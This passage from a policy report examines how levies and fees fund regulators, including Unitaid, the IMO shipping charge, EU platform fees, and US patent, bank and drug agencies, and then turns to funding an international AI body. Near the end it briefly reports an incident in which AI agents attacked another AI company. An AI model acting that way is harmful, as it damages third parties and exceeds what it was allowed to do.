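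The French government has more leverage over Unitaid than the passengers who pay the air ticket levy. A passenger who objects to Unitaid's work can avoid the levy only by not flying, while the government can lower the rate, abolish the charge or send Unitaid a smaller share. France participates voluntarily, so it would not be breaking a treaty. To Unitaid, the levy therefore looks much like a voluntary contribution from France.

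Other countries contribute too little to change this. By 2024 Cameroon, Chile, Congo, Guinea, Madagascar, Mali, Mauritius, Niger and South Korea also had the charge, and Norway gave part of the revenue from its carbon dioxide tax. Franczak and Abrar estimate that the levy raises about $300 million a year. If that figure is comparable with the French one, France supplies about three-quarters of the money, a far higher share than the United States owes to the UN's regular budget or Verisign pays to ICANN.

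Dependence on France doesn't necessarily mean capture, and Franczak and Abrar describe no case in which France used its position to change Unitaid's decisions. The levy also has advantages over an ordinary grant. It raises money from a dedicated source, so Unitaid's share doesn't compete as directly with schools and hospitals in the national budget. It costs little to collect, and the French government says it has seen no effect on air traffic or tourism. However, income tied to one industry falls when that industry shrinks, as happened during the COVID-19 pandemic.

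A measure of payer concentration can therefore mislead if it counts only the people who bear the cost. For Unitaid, the relevant count is the number of governments that can stop the money before it arrives. A treaty could remove some of this risk by requiring governments to pass on a fixed share, or by having airlines pay Unitaid directly, as refineries pay the oil funds. But governments that joined because they could leave might refuse to sign it. Franczak and Abrar list failed efforts to create similar levies, one on mining and drilling and another for countries damaged by climate change.

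### The charge on ship emissions

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, came close to creating a much larger levy. In April 2025 its environment committee approved the Net-Zero Framework, a set of rules to cut greenhouse gas emissions from ships. Sixty-three states supported it (The Maritime Executive, *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*). Ships over 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce about 85 per cent of the industry's carbon dioxide, would have had to use steadily cleaner fuel or pay (IMO, 2025).

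The rules measure the greenhouse gas emitted per unit of energy in a ship's fuel, from the fuel's production to its use. The starting average is 93.3 grams per megajoule. Bunker Index (2025) reports that the framework set two targets for 2028, an easier one of 89.57 grams and a stricter one of 77.44. A ship would pay $380 a tonne for emissions above the easier target and $100 a tonne for those between the two.

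Suppose a ship burns about 10,000 tonnes of ordinary fuel in 2028, which yields roughly 400 million megajoules at the average of 93.3 grams. It emits about 37,300 tonnes of greenhouse gas in total:

- It exceeds the easier target by 3.73 grams per megajoule, or 1,492 tonnes over the year, and pays $567,000 for them.
- The gap between the two targets is 12.13 grams, or 4,852 tonnes, which costs another $485,000.

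The owner pays about $1.05 million, or $28 for each tonne the ship emits. Because the targets tighten every year, the owner would owe about $4.7 million for the same ship by 2035 if prices stayed the same. The owner could instead use cleaner fuel or buy credits from ships that beat the stricter target. Pacific island states had wanted a simpler flat charge on emissions.

*Practical Gaps in the International Maritime Organization's Net-Zero Framework* (Williams and Sutton, 2025) cites an estimate that payments under the framework would have totaled $11 billion to $13 billion a year, more than three times the UN's regular budget for 2026. The money would have gone straight to a new Net-Zero Fund to reward cleaner ships and help developing countries. A governing board would have run the fund and reported to the IMO's environment committee.

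The fund was not meant to pay for the IMO's own staff, so it would not have made the agency itself much more independent. It would, however, have given an international body a large sum to distribute without annual grants from governments. A levy meant to end an activity is a poor way to pay for a permanent organisation, because the income may be temporary. Williams and Sutton expect payment to be the cheapest option for most conventional ships until at least 2031, but the fund would lose income as ships switched to cleaner fuel.

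States would have enforced the charge by inspecting ships in their ports. A ship sailing from Rotterdam to the United States would have needed a certificate covering its whole route, even if the United States had refused to take part. Williams and Sutton think that some older ships would have kept to routes between ports without checks, but that most valuable trade could not have done so. They are less confident about the fund, because the IMO has little experience managing climate finance and the much smaller Green Climate Fund took about five years to set up. Global Maritime Forum's *Delivering a just and equitable transition* also found limited progress on how the money would be managed.

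### How the United States and its allies stopped it

The relevant treaty had 108 parties, and the framework needed the support of two-thirds of those voting. If it passed, it would take effect automatically unless a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's merchant fleet, objected during a period of at least ten months. According to IMO, the rules would then bind every party that had not formally objected. This procedure favours new rules because parties that do not respond are treated as accepting them.

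The United States set out to defeat the measure. In August 2025 four members of the US cabinet, including Rubio and Lutnick, issued the *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*, which called the charge a global carbon tax on Americans "levied by an unaccountable UN organization". They said it would raise prices, help China and exclude fuels in which American industry leads, such as liquefied natural gas. They also told other governments that the United States would "not hesitate to retaliate" if it lost the vote. The threats included trade and port restrictions on countries that supported the measure, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year*.

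The United States may have fought the levy itself because a formal objection, though simpler, would have done little for American shipping companies. Their vessels would still have needed certificates in Rotterdam or Singapore.

The IMO denied that the charge was a tax, arguing that ships would pay only when they missed a target and that the money would go to a dedicated fund instead of national treasuries. The second argument was unlikely to reassure Washington, because bypassing treasuries, which makes a levy independent, also leads governments to call the recipient unaccountable.

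When the committee met in October, Saudi Arabia proposed postponing the decision for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, S&P Global reported. It needed only a simple majority, and states outside the treaty could also vote on it. In all, 127 states took part, at least 19 more than could have voted on the framework itself. Opponents therefore delayed the levy without having to defeat it in the vote its supporters had prepared for.

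In May 2026, the framework remained the only agreed basis for negotiation, despite a push to weaken or reopen it (Schuler, *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback*, 2026). It survived another round of talks in early September largely intact. According to the World Resources Institute (2026), in *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs*, most countries still supported the core design in December, including the fund.

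The committee nevertheless ended its session on 4 December without a vote on adoption. According to Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, the IMO's head, Arsenio Dominguez, argued that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate putting the rules into practice later. His concern is reasonable, since governments would have to enforce the charge in their own ports. But waiting for unity lets a determined minority hold up adoption even if it lacks the votes to defeat it.

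Members will now negotiate from an outline that would start the rules in 2029 and require ships to comply from 2030. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the outline would at first replace the two targets with one, without setting its level. Instead of paying into the fund, companies could also invest in projects that cut shipping emissions, and might profit from them. This idea came from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. A delegate told Carbon Brief that most of the money would then go to commercially attractive projects, and small island states would be the last to benefit.

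The investment option affects the fund's independence as well as the climate. If shipowners can choose where their money goes, they resemble donors who earmark their contributions, and the fund's board has less to distribute. The United States would go further and replace any mandatory charge with a voluntary reward scheme, according to Maritime Logistics Professional's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026).

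The next committee session is on 8 April 2027. The adjourned meeting could resume on 15 October that year if members agree, according to The Shipping Tribune's *IMO moves towards convergence on new rules to cut ship emissions*.

A levy needs the approval of the states whose money it would make less necessary. The United States and Saudi Arabia said they opposed the shipping charge mainly because of its cost, and both produce a great deal of oil, so the episode doesn't prove that they were protecting their influence as donors. It does show that a powerful state can use its leverage before a levy exists, through threats unrelated to the agency's budget. The oil funds were easier to set up because they limited the industry's costs. The shipping charge would mostly add to companies' costs, although the International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, wanted global rules and was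 disappointed by the delay.

### The EU's fee on large online platforms

The European Union makes some of the world's largest technology companies pay for their own supervision. Its Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they create, such as the spread of illegal content. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these duties and charges the companies an annual fee to cover the cost. Companies subject to the fee include Meta, TikTok, Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and X, according to a Reuters article carried by bbc.bm.

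The Commission estimates what supervision will cost and divides the sum among the companies in proportion to their services' average monthly users in the EU. No company pays more than 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income in the previous year, so one that made a profit of €20 billion owes at most €10 million. A company that made a loss owes nothing, however many users it has.

The ceiling protects companies with small profits at the expense of the others. If supervision cost €40 million and four platforms had equal numbers of users, each would owe €10 million. If one of them made a loss, the other three would have to cover its share and owe about €13.3 million each, provided each had made a profit of at least €27 billion and so stayed under its own ceiling.

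Meta and TikTok challenged their fees for 2023, the first that the Commission charged. According to Insurance Journal (2025), they argued that the method was flawed and produced disproportionate fees. The fees were small for companies of this size. Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) says that Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024. These companies have far more at stake in the Commission's decisions than in the fees, because the Act allows fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. A company with €100 billion in sales and €20 billion in profit could face a fine 600 times its largest possible fee.

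On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the two companies' fee decisions because the Commission had set the method for counting users in those individual decisions. The court held that a method meant for every platform belonged in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament or the member governments can block. eucrim, a European law journal, summarises the fault in Meta's case as a breach of the balance between the EU's institutions. In terms of the five questions, the court limited who could set the rate.

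The ruling did little to interrupt the funding, because the court found nothing wrong with the duty to pay and kept the annulled decisions in force while the Commission corrected the method. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the decisions could stay in force for at most 12 months after the judgments became final. The Commission did not have to repay the 2023 fees in the meantime. A company can therefore challenge the EU fee without gaining the leverage that the United States gets from withholding its UN dues.

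The Commission called the problem purely formal and said it would adopt a delegated act and then issue new fee decisions. Companies and EU institutions have a little over two months to appeal against such a judgment, so without an appeal the Commission had until about late November 2026 to do this. The correction may not end the dispute, because the court did not decide whether the Commission could fairly rely on outside companies' data to estimate user numbers (Tar and Newman, 2025, *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*). The levy is based on user numbers, so if a platform persuades a court to accept a lower count, it pays less and its competitors pay more.

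Of these four systems, the EU fee comes closest to what some people propose for AI companies. But the Commission has advantages that an international body would lack. EU law binds the companies directly, EU courts can settle disputes over the fee, and few platforms would give up the European market to avoid a charge of this size. The Commission can also draw on the EU's general budget, so it could still pay its supervisors if every platform refused to pay the fee.

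## How fee income affects a regulator's decisions

WIPO and ICANN make too few comparable decisions for researchers to measure whether fees influence them. National regulators make many more. A patent office rules on hundreds of thousands of applications a year, and a bank supervisor rates the same banks repeatedly, so researchers can check whether these decisions change when fee income changes.

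Fees could sway a regulator in three ways. The regulator may earn more when it approves an application than when it refuses one. The firms that pay it may be able to switch to a more lenient regulator. Or they may negotiate the terms of the fee, including what the regulator has to do in return. The evidence is best for income that rises with approvals, because there is a long record of US patent office decisions from before and after a change in the office's funding. The evidence on firms that switch is suggestive but harder to attribute to fees. Negotiation clearly changes how an agency works, but it is much less clear that it leads the agency to approve bad products.

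### Patents: income that rises with approvals

Until 1991 the US Patent and Trademark Office met about half of its costs from fees and the rest from taxes. Congress then raised the fees by about 70 per cent and left the office to fund itself from them. Congress kept examination fees low to avoid deterring inventors, and let the office recover the loss through fees on the patents it granted.

Frakes and Wasserman (2013), in *Does Agency Funding Affect Decisionmaking?*, give the fees for fiscal 2011, when an average examination cost the office about $3,600. Small businesses, individuals and non-profits paid half price. The table follows one application from each kind of applicant and shows the office's running balance:

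| Stage | Large company pays | Office's balance | Small applicant pays | Office's balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examination | $1,090 | −$2,510 | $545 | −$3,055 |
| Grant of the patent | $1,510 | −$1,000 | $755 | −$2,300 |
| Renewal after 3.5 years | $980 | −$20 | $490 | −$1,810 |
| Renewal after 7.5 years | $2,480 | +$2,460 | $1,240 | −$570 |
| Renewal after 11.5 years | $4,110 | +$6,570 | $2,055 | +$1,485 |

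The office loses $2,510 if it refuses the large company's application, but makes a net $6,570 if it grants the patent and the company renews it every time, because issuing and renewing a patent costs the office very little.

The office therefore gains most from patents that large companies will keep for a long time. At the first renewal date, owners kept about 94 per cent of semiconductor patents but only 62 per cent of patents on amusement devices. To collect another $6,800 in future renewal fees, the office could grant one extra patent in a field where owners pay nine-tenths of the renewal fees due over a patent's full term, or nine extra patents in a field where they pay a tenth. Even officials who disliked lowering their standards would do less damage by lowering them in the first field.

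Frakes and Wasserman tested whether the gap in grant rates between fields widened after the office came to depend on fees in 1991. They compared fields because a change in the overall grant rate could also reflect changes in the quality of applications. They obtained the office's records for 1983 to 2010 through freedom of information requests and sorted the applications into 37 technologies. When one field's renewal rate was ten percentage points higher than another's, its grant rate rose by 5.9 points more after 1991. The grant rate for large companies rose by 6.4 points relative to the rate for small applicants. These differences are substantial, given that the office granted about 70 per cent of the applications it disposed of. The discount that Congress created to help small inventors may have made the office less willing to give them patents.

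The effect also depended on whether the office could keep the money. From 1991 to 2003, Congress regularly diverted some of the fees to other spending. During that period, a ten-point difference in renewal rates was associated with a gap of about 3.4 points in grant rates, compared with about 10.5 points in later years.

Frakes and Wasserman also found larger gaps when the office's finances were weak, and concluded that its managers were trying to keep it running rather than expand it. That conclusion is less secure than the main result. The office's finances were weak in much the same years that Congress stopped holding back fees, so the two effects are hard to separate. When the researchers tested both together, weak finances no longer had a clear effect on the gap between technologies, though they still affected the gap between large and small applicants. Managers who wanted a bigger budget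 would also have responded once they could spend the fees they earned.

The main doubt about the study is that the gap opened several years after 1991, which leaves more room for other causes. Frakes and Wasserman think the delay arose because owners began paying the large third renewal fee in the early 1990s, which eased the office's finances for a while. In the same decade, courts and the office allowed patents on more software and business methods, and a trade agreement changed how long patents last. The result held when Frakes and Wasserman excluded the affected technologies and accounted for the change in patent length. They also found no sign that the gap had been widening before 1991, or that applicants had changed their filing habits in a way that would explain it. Applications from certain fields may still have improved in ways they did not measure.

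In a second study, *The Failed Promise of User Fees*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) found that the US patent office also gave some technologies shorter waits when its costs threatened to exceed its fees. A faster decision is worth money to an applicant, so a regulator can favour a payer without changing the outcome of any application.

The best reply comes from de Rassenfosse and Jaffe (2024), two economists whose report, *Framework for Analysis of U.S. Patent Fee Structure Options*, the patent office funded. They doubt that pressure on the office's budget affects examiners. Examiners receive no share of the fees, and the law requires them to grant a patent unless the application fails a specific test. Frakes and Wasserman had suggested one link, that examiners lose overtime when the office runs short of money, but they did not test it.

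De Rassenfosse and Jaffe also argue that the problem has gone away. Since 2011 the office has been able to set its own fees, so it can cover a shortfall by charging more. Raising fees would bring in money much sooner than granting extra patents and waiting years for the renewal fees. The argument is sensible, but they did not test whether the pattern of grants changed after 2011. It also depends on the office being free to raise its fees. An international regulator whose member states set the fees, as WIPO's do, could not raise them on its own.

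In testimony to the US Senate, Wasserman proposed a simpler protection, in which examination fees would cover the cost of examination and the issue fee would disappear. Owners would still pay renewal fees, because these encourage them to give up patents they no longer need, but that income would no longer fund the patent office.

An international body could charge the same for a refusal as for an approval, so that the fee gives it no reason to prefer approval. WIPO largely avoids this incentive because it doesn't decide whether to grant patents, while ICANN is more exposed because it collects yearly fees on new domain endings. A body that certified ships or laboratories and charged an annual fee for each valid certificate would have as strong an incentive to approve as the patent office does, and would lose income every time it withdrew a certificate.

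### Banks: payers who could change supervisors

Unlike American inventors, who have only one patent office to apply to, American banks can choose their supervisor by choosing their charter, the licence under which they operate. National banks answer to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency funded by fees from the banks it supervises. State banks answer to their state's supervisor, which also charges fees, and to one of two federal agencies that have traditionally examined them for free. Savings banks once had their own federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which was also funded by fees.

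When a bank changes its charter, its fees go to a different regulator. A supervisor that annoys a large bank therefore risks losing part of its budget to a rival agency. A bank may also switch simply because supervision usually costs less under a state charter.

In the best-known case, Countrywide, then the largest mortgage lender in the United States, moved its bank from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in March 2007. The Washington Post reported in 2008 that, according to Countrywide executives, OTS officials had presented their agency as the less antagonistic regulator.

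Countrywide's switch to the OTS shows that a supervisor was willing to court a large fee payer, but it is poor evidence that the OTS caused the company's collapse. Countrywide had made most of its worst loans before the switch, when the OCC supervised its bank and the Federal Reserve supervised the parent company. Ten months after the switch, Countrywide agreed to sell itself to Bank of America.

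Washington Mutual is a more informative case because the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had supervised it for years. A US Senate investigation reported in 2011 that the bank supplied between 12 and 15 per cent of the agency's income. The head of the OTS called the bank "my largest constituent" in an email. OTS examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008, but their superiors mostly relied on its promises to improve. The bank collapsed in September 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history.

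Dependence on one large payer is most dangerous for a regulator when that payer can switch to another regulator. Washington Mutual's share of the OTS budget was less than half of Verisign's likely share of ICANN's, but the bank had a stronger position because it could seek a charter from another regulator. Verisign can run .com only under a contract with ICANN.

Neither case can show how the OTS would have behaved if Congress had funded it. Its officials may have believed that bankers managed risk better than examiners did, and other American supervisors also missed the danger in mortgages. Congress nevertheless voted in 2010 to abolish the agency. The same law made it harder for a bank under a formal enforcement order to change its charter.

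*Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (Kisin and Manela, 2014) tested across many banks whether fees affect how supervisors treat them. Federal supervisors charged larger banks more, but the rate on each additional dollar of assets fell at set thresholds. Two banks on either side of a threshold are almost the same size, yet the supervisor earns less from further growth at the larger one. If supervisors care about fees, their treatment of banks should change around the threshold. Kisin and Manela concluded that supervisors were more lenient towards banks that paid higher fees, and that these banks took more risk. This design separates the effect of fees from that of size better than comparing large and small banks would. However, bank managers can plan around the thresholds, and the differences in fees near a threshold are small.

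A study of alternating bank examiners provides firmer numbers on leniency but less evidence about fees. US law requires state and federal examiners to take turns examining many state banks on a fixed schedule, so a bank can't choose which of them comes next. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare how the two judged the same bank under the same rules. Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. Under federal examiners, banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits, and held more capital against losses. States whose supervisors were especially lenient had more bank failures.

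Fee income could explain this pattern, because state supervisors charge the banks fees and could lose them to the OCC, while the federal examiners in the rotation don't depend on these banks for fees. But other differences between the two groups could also explain it. One of the federal agencies insures deposits, so it pays when a bank fails. State officials may worry more about local businesses that lose their loans when a bank has to hold more capital.

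An earlier version of *Inconsistent Regulators* attributed some of the differences between states to industry capture and to the characteristics of the staff. The version published in 2014 put more weight on state supervisors' concern for the local economy and, to a lesser extent, on their limited resources. It found no support for the idea that supervisors went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. The rotation is therefore excellent evidence that two regulators can apply the same rules differently, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from fees.

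Banks can also win leniency without paying their supervisor more. *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, which covers all US commercial and savings banks, finds that regulators were 44.7 per cent less likely to start enforcement action against banks that lobbied. These banks were riskier than the others, so better behaviour doesn't explain the difference.

Career prospects can have a similar effect. *A Regulator's Career Option* (2026) describes an estimate, from research on US federal employees, that 49 per cent of regulators in certain agencies respond to the prospect of a job in industry. These agencies have broad powers, little political supervision and frequent dealings with industries that pay well. The regulators who respond give up 7.4 per cent of what they could earn to keep that prospect open. They also start fewer enforcement actions and write rules that cost companies less.

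Both findings make it harder to blame fees for any particular act of leniency. They also apply to tax-funded agencies, so replacing fees with government grants would not remove these pressures.

Most international bodies, including WIPO and the ITU, have no direct competitor, so they are less at risk of losing payers. That risk would rise if states set up a second body for the same task, or let a firm choose which country inspects it. Where companies can change supervisors, tying the fee to the activity rather than to the chosen supervisor would remove much of the reward for poaching them.

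### Medicines: speed in exchange for fees

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so it can't choose its regulator as a bank can. The FDA also gains little income from each approval, because US law sets the total it may collect in prescription drug fees each year, adjusted for factors such as inflation and workload. About a fifth comes from applications and the rest from yearly fees on approved products. If the FDA approves one more product, the yearly fee on each of the others falls slightly, and the agency's total income hardly changes.

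Drug companies have influence mainly because they negotiate what the fees will buy. In the early 1990s, companies complained that the FDA took too long to review new medicines, and the agency wanted money for more reviewers. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992 provided the money, and in exchange the FDA agreed to complete most standard reviews within twelve months and reviews of especially promising medicines within six. It later shortened the standard target to ten months.

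The US General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001.

The law also restricted how the FDA could use the fees. At first, they could pay for reviewing a medicine before approval but not for monitoring its safety afterwards. Congress loosened this restriction in 2002 and removed it in 2007. For the first ten years, the fees therefore worked like an earmarked contribution. They expanded the review work that companies were waiting for, while the safety monitoring that might find problems with their products had to compete for ordinary government money.

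#### Approvals just before the deadline

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues looked for harm from the deadlines. After 1992, the FDA approved an unusual number of medicines in the weeks just before a deadline. Carpenter and his colleagues compared medicines the agency approved in the two months before the deadline with similar ones it approved at other times. The odds that a company later withdrew the medicine for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for those approved near the deadline, and the odds of a new warning of the most serious kind were 4.4 times as high.

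Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is very uncertain, and the study's plausible range was 1.3 to 27.8. The risk appears to be higher, but it is unclear by how much.

FDA staff replied in the same journal that some of the data were wrong and that the link was not statistically significant in the FDA's own records. Carpenter's team corrected the data and maintained its conclusion. There were so few withdrawals that moving a handful of medicines from one group to the other can change the result. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and other colleagues, examined more kinds of safety problem and again found more of them among approvals made just before a deadline.

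Another explanation is that the FDA approves the easy medicines early and is still reviewing the difficult ones when the deadline arrives. The difficult medicines might have caused more problems after approval however long the review had lasted. The comparison group includes some medicines that missed their deadline, which were presumably difficult too, so difficulty probably doesn't explain everything. But the FDA did not assign medicines to early or late decisions at random.

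Even if the deadlines caused the problems, fee funding did not necessarily cause them. Congress could have imposed the same deadlines on a tax-funded agency, and reviewers would have hurried just as much. The fees matter here because they gave companies a chance to ask for the deadlines.

#### What faster approval gained

Patients can also die while a useful medicine waits for approval. The economist Tomas Philipson and three colleagues tried to compare the two risks in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008). They estimated that faster access under PDUFA saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their upper limit on the harm was about 56,000 years of life, lost to medicines that companies submitted in the Act's first decade and later withdrew for safety reasons.

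On these figures the Act did far more good than harm. The upper limit on harm is too high in one respect, because the FDA would have approved some of those medicines anyway. But it leaves out harm from medicines that stayed on sale with a new warning, which may outnumber those withdrawn. The benefit estimate also assumes that the Act caused the faster reviews, although approval times had begun to fall before 1992.

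The General Accounting Office's figures give some support to Philipson's side. Companies withdrew 3.1 per cent of the new drugs the FDA approved in the eight years up to 1992, and 3.5 per cent of those it approved in the next eight. A difference that small could easily be chance. The figures are also compatible with Carpenter's finding, since an average over all approvals could hide a rise in problems among the rushed ones.

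Philipson's estimate shows the value of paying for enough reviewers, and a government grant of the same size would have paid for just as many. Carpenter's results concern a condition attached to the money, a deadline for each decision. Together, they suggest that a regulator should welcome income that lets it work faster but be wary of promising such deadlines.

#### The talks on the next fee law

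In fiscal 2024, fees supplied about 46 per cent of the FDA's total budget of some $7.2 billion. They covered roughly two-thirds of its spending on human medicines.

Congress renews the prescription drug fees for five years at a time, and according to the FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page, the agency will need new legislation to collect them after September 2027. Before each renewal, the FDA and the companies negotiate a "commitment letter" that sets out what the agency will do in return for the fees. The deadline puts pressure on the FDA because its reviewers' salaries depend on a deal. In 2022, Congress renewed the fees hours before they were due to lapse.

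Orelli (2026) reports in *BIO 2026* that the FDA and industry needed 127 negotiating sessions to agree on the letter for fiscal 2028 to 2032. At a session on 26 March 2026, FDA staff went through draft wording with industry representatives, including people from Amgen, Pfizer, Vertex and Bayer (FDA, 2026). BIO (2026), which represents biotechnology companies, describes itself as "a lead industry negotiator" of the agreement.

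Patients and consumers have a smaller role. The FDA held its seventh consultation meeting with their representatives on 20 May, partly to confirm that the talks with industry had finished, and it lasted half an hour (FDA, 2026). These groups can still comment in public and lobby Congress, but by then the FDA and the companies have a finished text that neither wants to reopen.

Companies also bargained over the fees themselves. The Trump administration wanted them to carry out more early research in the United States, and negotiators discussed a $10 million penalty for companies that first tested a medicine in humans abroad. By April, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026), the industry appeared to have replaced the penalty with a $2 million discount for companies that ran those trials in the United States. This shows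 that payers can change a fee while it is still a proposal, in which case there is no refusal to pay on record. It is not evidence about whether the FDA will approve unsafe medicines.

The FDA published the proposed letter in August and took comments until 16 October 2026. It must send a final version to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). Congress makes the final decision and can still change the terms, but it receives a package that took more than a year to negotiate, with a date after which the FDA can't collect the fees.

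The companies that pay the FDA's fees are in a stronger position than ICANN's registrars, because the FDA can't bill anyone else if they refuse. An international body whose fee expired every few years would face the same difficulty, and probably a worse one, because many governments would have to agree on the renewal instead of one legislature. A permanent fee that adjusted automatically for inflation would give payers fewer occasions to ask for something in return.

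### Medicines regulation across the European Union

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is closer to an international body than the FDA is, since it assesses medicines for all members of the European Union. It also depends more on fees, which supply roughly nine-tenths of its income. Most of the rest comes from the EU budget.

The EMA relies more on fees than the FDA does, but there is little sign that this alone makes it more lenient. Staff of the two agencies compared their decisions on 107 applications from 2014 to 2016 and reported in 2020 that the agencies had agreed on 91 per cent at first and 98 per cent in the end. This is a weak test, because companies pay large fees to both agencies and may submit only the medicines they expect both to accept. But it does suggest that a fee share of nine-tenths need not produce very different decisions from a share of two-thirds.

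EU legislation sets the EMA's fees without a common expiry date, so companies lobby over the rates but do not negotiate the agency's future income every five years. The agency passes part of the money to national regulators, whose experts do much of the assessment. Those regulators have a financial interest in attracting the work, although a committee with members from every EU country makes the final recommendation.

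For some medicines in the EU, a company can also ask a national regulator of its choosing to lead the assessment, much like charter choice. Other countries normally accept the result unless they see a serious risk to public health. The lead regulator earns fees for the work, so national agencies have a reason to compete for applications. They may compete by being quick and competent, which helps patients, or by being easy to satisfy.

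EU governments have closed this route for the medicines where a mistake might matter most, by requiring companies to take new cancer treatments and most biotechnology products to the EMA. Other international regimes often rely on national inspectors because states don't want to pay for a large central staff or give foreigners access to sensitive sites. If every member accepts every other member's certificates, a firm can look for the easiest inspector, and the international body may lose control of the standard even if it never received a fee from that firm.

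## Proposals to fund an AI body from compute, licences or revenue

No international body yet licenses or inspects advanced AI systems, so every proposal for funding such a body involves an agency that governments have not agreed to create. What the agency could charge for would depend partly on its tasks. If it tested every new model, it could bill developers for the tests, but if it only wrote standards, it would need a levy or money from governments.

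### Where the talks stand

On 22 September 2026 leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of the most capable AI models before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body to set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI passes agreed thresholds, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*. The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore signed, but the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not. Most of the companies that a levy would charge are based in the United States and China.

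President Trump told the General Assembly the same day that the United States rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). But Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reports that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the likely payers, were going to the UN to ask for oversight.

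Britain wants to use its coming G20 presidency to broker a worldwide deal on AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain could be an "honest broker" because of its ties with the EU, the United States and China, and the expertise of its AI Security Institute (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham wants the UK to use its G20 presidency*, 2026). He spoke of an agreement rather than an agency. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General Guterres asked governments to set up a framework for managing AI risks by next year, with independent oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

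China has meanwhile created its own organisation. In July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Its founding agreement commits it to making AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). It is not a licensing body. If it became one, and a Western-led group set up another, AI companies might be able to choose between supervisors, as American banks once did.

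The UN already has a scientific panel on AI, with 40 members who review research on the technology's risks and opportunities. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 through its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). In the resolution, the Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources". According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, the Assembly also encouraged states and others to make voluntary contributions, which they must disclose publicly.

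At a press conference transcribed by the United Nations, a South African journalist told Guterres that the UN had no resources to spare. Guterres said he was sure there would be many ways to find the money. The AI panel still depends on gifts and on a budget already strained by one member state's arrears. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* notes that the United States insisted on a recorded vote when the Assembly appointed the panel's members. The Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms in the session that opens in September 2027.

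Despite its limited funding, the panel published a brief in September 2026 on an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) describes the brief as a warning of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. But reviewing published research is cheap, while an inspectorate would have to pay for engineers, secure premises and a great deal of computing power.

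### AI taxes meant for other purposes

Few people have proposed an international levy to pay for AI oversight. Politicians and economists have published many plans to tax AI, but nearly all would give the money to national governments. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists charges on data centres, chips, cloud computing and AI revenue, among others, all for American local, state or federal authorities.

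Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time tax on certain AI companies, payable in shares worth half of each company. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that the shares could go into a national wealth fund that would make yearly payments to Americans. Representative Greg Casar's bill sets a narrower tax and specifies how the government should spend the revenue, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed an "AI Horizon Fund" that the industry would pay for. The Tax Foundation, a Washington research group, notes that he hasn't settled on a tax, though he mentions profits and revenues as possibilities.

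Faivre and Cen (2026) argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that an AI tax can both discourage harm and give public authorities a steady income for building their capacity to oversee the technology. That use of the money is closer to the purpose of an AI body. Laurence Tubiana, a French diplomat who helped design the Paris climate agreement, co-chairs a task force on international levies. Her proposal to tax AI and cryptocurrencies is more international, but the money would pay for climate action, according to Rinnovabili's *Taxing AI and crypto could fund climate action, says Paris Agreement architect*. Franczak and Abrar's suggestion, mentioned earlier, that the UN earn licensing income from AI firms would give the money to an international body but not reserve it for a regulator.

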